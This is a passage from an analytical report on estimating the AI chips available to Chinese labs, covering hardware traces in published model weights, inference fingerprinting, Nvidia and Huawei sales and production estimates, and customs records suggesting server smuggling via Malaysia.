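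Technical detail can also influence chipmakers. Both the V3 and V4 reports include advice to hardware designers. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates how much network speed a chip needs for its kind of model and argues that anything beyond that brings little benefit. A lab can seek better hardware this way without revealing how many chips it has.

Disclosure is riskier for Chinese labs than for American ones. Admitting to banned Nvidia chips carries legal risk, and naming a supplier could cause trouble for it, as Alibaba's denial about H200s suggests. Ríos and colleagues also cite a report that Chinese authorities urged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, so a lab that relied on Nvidia might prefer not to say so. Zhipu, by contrast, could present its use of Ascend as a success for Chinese technology.

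These incentives give labs good reason to publish training runs that were small, efficient and legal, and to say nothing about the rest. Every chip that the labs in the table named for training was a type that Chinese companies could once buy legally. The newest of them, the H800, has been off the legal market since October 2023. Averaging the published counts would therefore tend to underestimate the size of the clusters that Chinese labs use now.

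## Traces of hardware in published model weights

A model's published weights can reveal which chips a lab used, even if its technical report leaves them out. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, described a way to work out from a model's weights what kind of chip produced them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the weights of six recent Chinese models match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies in China have never been able to buy legally. US officials and journalists had already made similar claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but without publishing technical evidence.

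### How the method works

Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a single starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. PyTorch, the software behind most large models, splits this work among many threads, which run in parallel on the chip. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, and the threads fill positions in the model in rotation.

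The thread count therefore determines where each number ends up. The table shows how three threads fill the first eight positions in a model, and how four do. "A2" means the second number in thread A's sequence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

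According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), each processor core on a chip runs 2,048 threads when the chip fills a large model. The H800, the H200 and the main server version of the H100 have 132 cores, so each uses 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and each use 303,104 threads. The GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores per chip and use 311,296 threads per chip.

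Training then changes the weights, but some change much less than others. A model has a row of weights for every entry in its vocabulary, and if an entry never appears in the training text, its row stays almost exactly as it started. Most other weights keep only a weak statistical relationship to their starting values. *SeedPrints* (2025), a paper on tracing which models descend from which, found that biases from the starting values remain measurable throughout training, but it did not try to identify chips.

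DePue collected weights that might preserve traces of hardware and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced those weights. He then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights he had kept out of the search. Dividing its thread count by 2,048 gives the number of cores, which points to a family of chips.

He scored each match in sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation. A weak trace can score highly if it recurs across enough weights. For example, a correlation of 0.1 between predicted and actual values over 250,000 weights is a 50-sigma result.

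### Which models match which chips

The table shows where each of the four labs switched from Hopper to Blackwell, with the models' release dates. Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, makes the Ling models.

| Lab | Last main model to match Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
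| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six Blackwell matches may represent only five full training runs. K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as K3, so it may be the same model with extra post-training.

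The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, the phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun all match Hopper. These companies may still have Blackwell chips, because the traces date from when a lab created the weights, and labs often build new releases on old weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, consists mostly of Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Without that part, the model would have looked like evidence that Moonshot was still using only Hopper.

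A match also doesn't show whether a lab used other chips. Zhipu's newest readable model matches Hopper, although Ríos and colleagues found that the company had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model, which is consistent with Meituan's account but doesn't identify the chips.

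The method cannot distinguish between the H800, H100 and H200, because all three have 132 cores. Chinese companies could once buy the H800 legally but never the H100, so a Hopper match doesn't show whether a lab broke export rules. It also can't confirm DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s, since grey-market H100s would have left the same pattern.

### How reliable the matches are

The Blackwell matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. With 6 trillion combinations to try, some will fit well by accident, and Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma. That is slightly cautious, because the expected figure is just over 7 if the noise follows a normal distribution. Each of the six models has at least one match of 49 sigma or more, and the highest score is 1,385 sigma. No reported individual test scores below 20 sigma.

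A high score could still reflect a systematic mistake, such as attributing a thread layout to the wrong chip. To check for this, DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it agreed with the developer every time. A method that misread one model in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time, so this test alone does not rule out occasional errors. For Blackwell, the most useful example is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights match a chip with 152 cores, as K3's do.

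DePue also reproduced the starting weights of two models on physical chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that ordinary PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and that 445 of those rows were identical in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For K3, only 13 rows had survived training well enough to use, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

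The only alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X, which a lab could set up to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. He confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. To tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's, he used a calculation that they round slightly differently. In V4-Flash, he found 377 values where the two results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none.

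That test settled the question for V4-Flash but was inconclusive for the other five models, including K3. DePue considers it very unlikely that those models used AMD chips, because every chip in a cluster would have to be set up in a non-standard way. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so if a lab used it, the study would be wrong about the manufacturer but still right that the lab had access to restricted hardware.

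DePue published his test code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the experiments. Antipov reported that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. The four labs and Nvidia do not appear to have replied publicly. Nvidia had called an earlier report of smuggling by DeepSeek "far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips was taking place, an admission that Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China* (2026) examined the next day. His testimony does not confirm the study's findings, because smuggling is only one way to get access to a Blackwell chip.

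### From creating the weights to training the model

The traces date from when a lab created the model's starting weights. Labs usually create these at the start of a training run, on the chips that will do the training, but they can also create them on one system and train them on another.

DePue's public statements differ on whether the evidence is conclusive. His post on X, quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the labs had built their newest models on Blackwell, but his report says the traces support this conclusion "without proving" it. PC Format calls the evidence circumstantial, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it strong. Both descriptions are fair if "strong" refers to where the weights began and "circumstantial" to where the training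 took place.

The method detects only the type of chip on which a model's weights were created, but its results matched the chips that developers said they had used for all 24 models with disclosed hardware. This suggests that labs usually create and train a model on the same type of chip. However, developers who disclose their hardware may have simpler set-ups than those who don't, and Nemotron-3 Ultra shows that a disclosed chip may have been used for only one phase of training.

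The timing of the releases also suggests that the four labs trained on Blackwell. All four released their first Blackwell-matching models within about seven months of one another. It is hard to see why each would have created its initial weights on a scarce, fast chip and then moved the whole run to a slower one.

K3 is the hardest case. Several of Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot trained it on H200s supplied by Alibaba, but its weights match the GB200 or GB300. Moonshot may have created the weights on Blackwell chips and trained them on H200s, or used both types of chip at different stages. Bloomberg's sources may also have been wrong about the type of chip, as Alibaba's denial suggests. The traces aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

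News reports say that DeepSeek trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. A match with Nvidia's Blackwell chips is consistent with those reports but doesn't show how much of the training ran on each type of chip.

### From using the chips to owning them

Even if all four labs trained on Blackwell, they may not have owned the chips. The evidence concerns the compute they used, and it shows that they had access to at least some Blackwell chips, through purchase, rental or a partner.

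The labs could have rented chips abroad, since the US rule restricting this took effect only on 19 November 2026. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by China Money Network, gave the example of chips in Johor operating "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In the study, DePue does not claim to show where the chips were, how the labs gained access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

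According to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said some of this access was in Thailand. If the government is right, Moonshot owns some Blackwell chips, but K3's weights would look the same whether the model was trained on owned or rented machines.

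The traces also can't show how many chips a lab used. The thread layout is the same on one GB200 as on 10,000, so a match by itself is evidence of at least one chip. DeepSeek and Moonshot each have weights that match both Blackwell layouts, so each lab used at least two types of Blackwell machine. This makes it less likely that either lab had access to only a single test server.

### Estimated size of the training runs

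Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each run needed. It calculated these figures from the model's size and the amount of training data, using the formula from the previous section. It used the traces only to determine which chip's speed to use.

| Model | Blackwell chips, low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
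| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The estimates assume 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. They also assume that each lab trained its model on the type of chip that created the weights. For V3, the method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, though 35% also happens to be the utilisation that fits that run.

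The traces help with V4-Pro, because the formula alone is consistent with either 5,400 H800s or 7,000 Ascend 910Cs. If DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips, the same 60-day run needed only about 2,200. The total computation is the same in each case, but anyone searching sales or smuggling records would now look for fewer chips of a different type.

The estimates for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro can be added together because the two models match different chips. The central estimates add up to between 3,000 and 4,000 Blackwell chips, or about 7,500 to 10,000 H100e. This total depends on guesses about utilisation and the length of the runs, so it is not a lower bound, unlike the 5,200 H100e calculated from the group's own papers. Adding the low ends of the two ranges gives only 1,000 chips.

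The estimate for K3 is weaker because Moonshot has not said how much text it used. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* reports that DeepSeek disclosed its token counts and that the other counts are estimates. In 60 days, 3,000 Blackwell chips could train K3 on about 22 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, it would have needed about 4,600 chips for the same period.

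Antipov gives higher figures from the same study, with about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs. The central estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Both sets of figures fit within the study's ranges, and DePue says he has little confidence in the numbers.

The assumed length of the run matters just as much. If Moonshot used the 20,000 chips in Bloomberg's report and finished K3 within weeks, an estimate of its chip count that assumed a run of two to three months would be far too low.

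DePue estimated that a Blackwell chip costs about $70,000, based on a *Wall Street Journal* report about 36,000 chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than $500 million. He also says the labs have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled chips, but this is much less certain, because a lab that rents chips pays only for the time it uses. Renting 2,500 chips for 75 days would cost about $22 million even at $5 per chip-hour, an illustrative price well above the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for the H800.

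### Identifying chips from a running model's answers

A second method tries to identify the chips that serve a model to users. Computers round the results of their calculations, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model can produce slightly different results on each. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation whose exact answer is 1 comes out as about 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences are usually invisible, but when a model rates two words as almost equally likely, they can change which one it outputs.

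Wimbauer and colleagues ran three small open models on 30 combinations of software and hardware and asked each model thousands of questions designed to expose these differences. They then trained a classifier to identify the combination from the written answers alone. When the models always chose the likeliest next word, the classifier identified the chip correctly every time, and as few as 113 questions were enough to identify both the chip and the software. When the models chose words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, average accuracy for the chip fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing.

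The test covered only three Nvidia chips, the A100, the H100 and the smaller L4. To use it on a Chinese lab's service, an analyst would need to know exactly which model was running and have access to that model on every chip the lab might be using, including the H20 and Huawei's Ascend. That is possible in principle for open models such as DeepSeek's, but not for closed ones. The analyst would also have no control over how the service grouped users' requests, which affects the results.

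If the method worked under those conditions, it could show whether a lab was serving users on restricted chips, which the traces in its weights cannot reveal. It would still identify only the type of chip that produced the answers the analyst received. A lab could use other chips for other customers, and the answers would not show how many chips it had or who owned them.

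## Chipmakers' sales and factory output

Traces in a model's weights can identify the type of chip a lab used but not the number. Sales and production records give fairly good chip counts for China as a whole, but they rarely show who bought the chips.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells in China, so analysts estimate the number from its revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI does this. Epoch takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing hardware and uses remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls to split it among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's estimated price.

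The H20 is the simplest case because Nvidia designed it for China. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's sales, which suggests H20 sales of about $13.3 billion. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s that spring, before the US ban. Together these come to just under $18 billion, which is Epoch AI's total for China's H20 imports before the ban.

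| Period | H20 sales | Assumed price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
| Spring 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
| Total | $17.9 billion | | 1.49 million |

ChinaTalk gives almost the same number, 1,495,352 chips. The match isn't independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its count from Epoch AI's data.

The H20's price is uncertain. You et al. estimate that it was between $10,000 and $15,000 in 2024 and between $10,000 and $13,000 in 2025. Across those ranges, the same revenue corresponds to between 1.24 million and 1.79 million H20s, or 186,000 to 268,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

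The 13% share is another approximation. Liu reports in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Nvidia's China sales that year were $17 billion, or 13% of its total revenue, which includes products such as gaming cards. Applying that share to computing revenue assumes that China accounted for the same share of Nvidia's AI chip sales as of its other sales. If China had spent the whole $17 billion on H20s, the count would be about 300,000 higher.

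Revenue is a much better guide than orders to how many chips Chinese companies received. They ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of them that spring, and it shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter to July, as Fortune (2025) reported. Counting orders would have added 1.4 million chips to an estimate, instead of about 400,000.

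Analysts can test the method against figures from Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The Hopper estimate is close partly because You and colleagues raised their price assumptions after a corrected version of the model came out above Huang's figure. Nvidia has published no similar count for the H20.

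### Legal purchases of foreign chips

The table gives ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the foreign AI chips that Chinese companies had bought legally.

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | over 460,000 |

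The 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. ChinaTalk is more confident in this category than in any other part of its national total, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

The A100 estimate is the weakest. Nvidia designed its later chips for the Chinese market, but it sold the same A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess what share went to China. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 20%. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 198,000 A100s assumes a 15% share, the true number could be from 132,000 to 264,000. Epoch AI's sales data also begin in 2022, so they miss the A100's first year and a half on the market, when High-Flyer built its cluster of 10,000 A100s.

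Nvidia never published separate sales figures for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI's analysts inferred them from China's share of data-centre revenue, which was 19% at the time. How they split that revenue between the two models affects the estimated number of chips much more than the estimated computing power. At typical prices, $1 billion buys about 82,000 A800s, with the computing power of 26,000 H100s, or about 34,000 H800s, with the computing power of 34,000 H100s.

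AMD's accounts combine AI chips with other server processors, so analysts have to estimate AI chip sales from occasional remarks, such as a statement that AI chip revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. You et al. were unsure whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X, its chip for China, in large numbers. Removing it would lower the total by less than 5%.

The H200 reached China too late to be included in ChinaTalk's count. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Nvidia shipped its first H200s there in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, and they brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Licensed sales in the next quarter were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

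The estimate of 65,000 H200s for those autumn sales uses a street price, which includes the rest of the server and the reseller's profit. Huang's figures for sales outside China, $100 billion for 4 million Hopper chips, imply that Nvidia receives about $25,000 per chip. At that price, the autumn sales come to 96,000 chips, and the summer sales add at most 36,000. Nvidia may charge more in China to cover a 25% US tariff that Reuters describes, and a higher price would lower the count. Chinese companies have therefore probably bought between 65,000 and 130,000 H200s under licence. That raises the legal total to between about 530,000 and 590,000 H100e.

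### How analysts count Chinese-made chips

Huawei doesn't disclose its AI chip sales, so analysts estimate how many chips its suppliers could have produced. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into pieces called dies. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is the yield. A finished AI chip also needs memory, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the main one. Two limits therefore apply:

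chips the dies allow = dies produced × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips the memory allows = memory available ÷ memory per chip

The number of AI chips a company can make is limited by its supply of working dies or its supply of memory, whichever is enough for fewer chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one main die and the 910C has two. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a reported yield, the share of dies that work, of below 50% at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. With enough memory, a million dies would make about 250,000 910Cs at a 50% yield and 450,000 at 90%.

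ChinaTalk estimates the output of Huawei and nine smaller Chinese makers as follows.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
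| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Total | about 2.4 million | about 904,000 |

The smaller makers together produced almost as many chips as Huawei but less than a quarter of the computing power. Some of their counts stop in mid-2025. ChinaTalk left out a few other companies, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because it could not find specifications for their chips.

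The 90% interval for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many H100e Huawei's chips are worth. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. Using 60% instead of the specified 77% would cut the 910Cs' contribution from 499,000 to 390,000 H100e.

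### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

ChinaTalk's Ascend counts equal the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025, which Epoch synthesised from other analysts' work. McGuire, and You and colleagues, report estimates from the US Commerce Department, news organisations, the investment research firm Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. The highest estimate for 2025 is four times the lowest.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
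|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | | 200,000 |
| *Financial Times* | 200,000 | |
| 36Kr | 400,000 | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 (910C only) |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | | 300,000–400,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, according to McGuire | | 200,000–300,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, according to You and colleagues | 500,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 |

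The two estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output attributed to SemiAnalysis differ by at least 500,000 chips, probably because they assume different supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire reports that the firm thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the United States had restricted HBM exports in December 2024. The higher estimate consists of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which would need about 1.46 million dies. Both estimates therefore imply nearly the same number of dies.

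Epoch AI has since published evidence that Huawei had foreign memory to draw on, citing a teardown of a 910C that found HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, along with main dies from TSMC. Epoch AI concluded that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. This supports the higher estimates, although one teardown can't show how large the stockpile was.

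SMIC's low yield matters less for 2024 and 2025 because Huawei also had dies made by TSMC. Export controls barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, but companies acting for Huawei ordered them anyway. Blablová and Rahman put the number at more than 2 million, and McGuire at nearly 3 million. Epoch AI estimates that in those two years Huawei made 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which needed about 1.9 million working dies. TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of that, even if SMIC had produced very few.

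The Commerce Department gave its figure of 200,000 in June 2025. You and colleagues suggest it may include only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. If so, the figure could be accurate and still be far below the number of chips Chinese customers received. If it instead covered every Ascend chip, and all were 910Cs, China's domestic total would fall from 904,000 to about 530,000 H100e, just below ChinaTalk's 90% interval.

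For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up its sources of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese-made memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The forecast of 880,000 H100e is more than Huawei's output in the previous two years combined. An earlier forecast of Huawei's output was too high. SemiAnalysis projected sales of about 550,000 910Bs in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*, but later put the number at 450,000. Epoch AI's model also assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, so its later output will depend more on Chinese factories and smuggling.

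### China's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI also uses these sales estimates to tally who owns AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%.

Epoch AI calculates China's share by counting every Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market (such as the H20), 10% to 20% of A100s, every Huawei Ascend and AMD's sales to China. This gives about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from Nvidia and 710,000 from Huawei, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. The method slightly overcounts China's H20s, because Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a customer elsewhere.

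The 5% figure for China's share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now shows as a separate category, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes chips from the nine smaller Chinese makers, because the dataset covers only Huawei's domestic chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for those makers would raise the share by about one percentage point.

### Finding the buyers

National sales figures help little in estimating one lab's holdings, because their margin of error can be many times larger than the holdings themselves. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, about 2% of the estimated 1.49 million sold in China. Uncertainty about the H20's price alone could shift the national estimate by 250,000 or more in either direction, so the sales data can't confirm or rule out DeepSeek's 30,000.

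News reports sometimes name the largest buyers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together accumulated about 1 million H20s by the time of the April 2025 ban, according to a Nikkei Asia report described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. That would leave about 500,000 for all other companies in China combined. But the three had asked for delivery by the end of May, so they may have received fewer than 1 million before the ban.

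Company accounts can set a loose upper limit on chip purchases. Tencent's investment rose to 53 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute. That would buy 320,000 H200s at $25,000 each, but Tencent reportedly received only about 10,000 that summer. Its investment also pays for buildings, networks and other kinds of chips, and the total doesn't show how much was spent on each.

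Filings are more useful when a company that rents its chips reports its computing costs separately. If a start-up spent $100 million on computing in a year at $2 per GPU-hour, it bought 50 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips all year. At $4 per GPU-hour, the same spending would cover half as many. An analyst would still need to know the type of chip and the rental price. The result would also be an average for the year, which could hide a much larger cluster rented for a few weeks of training.

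## Customs and trade records

Sales figures show how many chips left the manufacturers, but not where resellers later sent them. Customs offices record goods as they cross a border, whoever sold them, so trade records can reveal chips that reached China through another country. These records miss undeclared goods, and even an honest declaration rarely identifies the chip inside a server.

### What a customs record contains

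A company that exports goods declares a product code, a value, a weight or quantity, and the destination country. Governments add up these declarations and publish monthly totals, usually without company names. An analyst can learn how much China spent on Malaysian computers in a given month, but not who bought them.

Customs codes come from the Harmonized System, a product list that nearly every country uses. Heading 8471 covers all computers, from $500 laptops to AI servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Longer codes within the heading separate laptops from most servers, but no internationally agreed code separates AI servers from ordinary ones. Processors shipped on their own have a different code, 8542.31, which covers AI chips as well as the processors used in phones and cars.

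OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from a trade-data website, uses code 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. In 2023, world imports were $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same period was $47.5 billion. The first code therefore covers far more than AI chips, and the second probably misses some AI servers. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, which relies on similar codes, warns against treating its totals as a count of AI chips.

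Weight can help separate AI servers from other goods under the same customs code, because AI servers are unusually expensive for their weight. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $300,000 it is worth about $2,300 a kilogram. If a month's shipments under one code averaged $1,000 a kilogram and the other goods were worth $500 a kilogram, AI servers would make up 28% of the weight and 64% of the value. If the other goods were worth only $300 a kilogram, the AI servers' share of the value would be 80%, so the method gives only a rough split.

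### The gap between China's and Malaysia's records

The exporting country and the importing country usually each record the same trade. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics and compare them to find gaps. This requires each country's original figures. BACI, the database behind both OEC's and World Trade Atlas' totals, merges the two reports into a single number, which removes the gap.

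*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) applies this method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or about five-sixths of what China recorded.

Large gaps also occur in ordinary trade. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the United States records fewer imports from China than China records as exports to the United States. That gap has grown greatly since the first trade war and widened by another $25 billion in 2025. US trade with Vietnam has a smaller gap in the opposite direction. American importers can save on tariffs by understating what they buy from China or labelling Chinese goods as Vietnamese, and either practice would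 help produce this pattern.

The exporter of the Malaysian servers had more reason than the importer to hide the trade. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI notes in its study of smuggling, so a Chinese buyer could declare a restricted server without much risk. A seller in Malaysia who declared the same server would leave evidence of a breach of US law. Smuggling would therefore tend to produce the mismatch in the records, where China reports high imports and Malaysia reports low exports.

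The seller had less incentive to misdeclare at first. As of June 2025, Malaysia did not treat Nvidia-powered servers as controlled goods under its own law, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced US AI chips that July. For most of the two years in Juniewicz's comparison, an honest declaration would therefore not have broken any Malaysian rule on AI chips.

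### Innocent explanations for the gap

Differences in valuation are too small to explain the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these add only a few per cent for goods this expensive. Resale prices could matter more, since Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But if Malaysian sellers declared the original price and Chinese buyers declared double, $0.6 billion of exports would appear as $1.2 billion of imports, still far below $3.8 billion.

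Shipping delays, such as when a server leaves Malaysia in December and reaches China in January, explain even less of the gap because over two years they affect only shipments at the start and end of the period. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a one-month delay would typically shift about that much. Doubled prices and a one-month delay together would still leave about $2.4 billion unexplained.

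Re-exports are a more serious possibility. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records the last destination it knows of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, and the distributor resells it to Shanghai. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, and China would record an import from Malaysia, even if every declaration was truthful. An analyst could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to explain the gap. Even if they are, the trade might still be illegal, because the servers could contain restricted chips.

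The same rule could make the gap too small. If a server made in Taiwan passes through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declares its origin correctly, China records an import from Taiwan. Goods that enter China undeclared don't appear in its records.

Shippers may misclassify goods by mistake or to smuggle them. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In June, they had seized 72 servers labelled "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Officials linked both shipments to a syndicate that they suspected of five smuggling attempts. If such a shipment had reached China and the buyer had declared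 it as servers, it would have added to the gap.

Both seizures came after the period that Juniewicz studied, and officials said only that the destination was elsewhere in Asia. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, provided more direct evidence of the route. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the company said it had sent the server to Malaysia. One server is enough to show that the route exists, but not to estimate how many servers take it.

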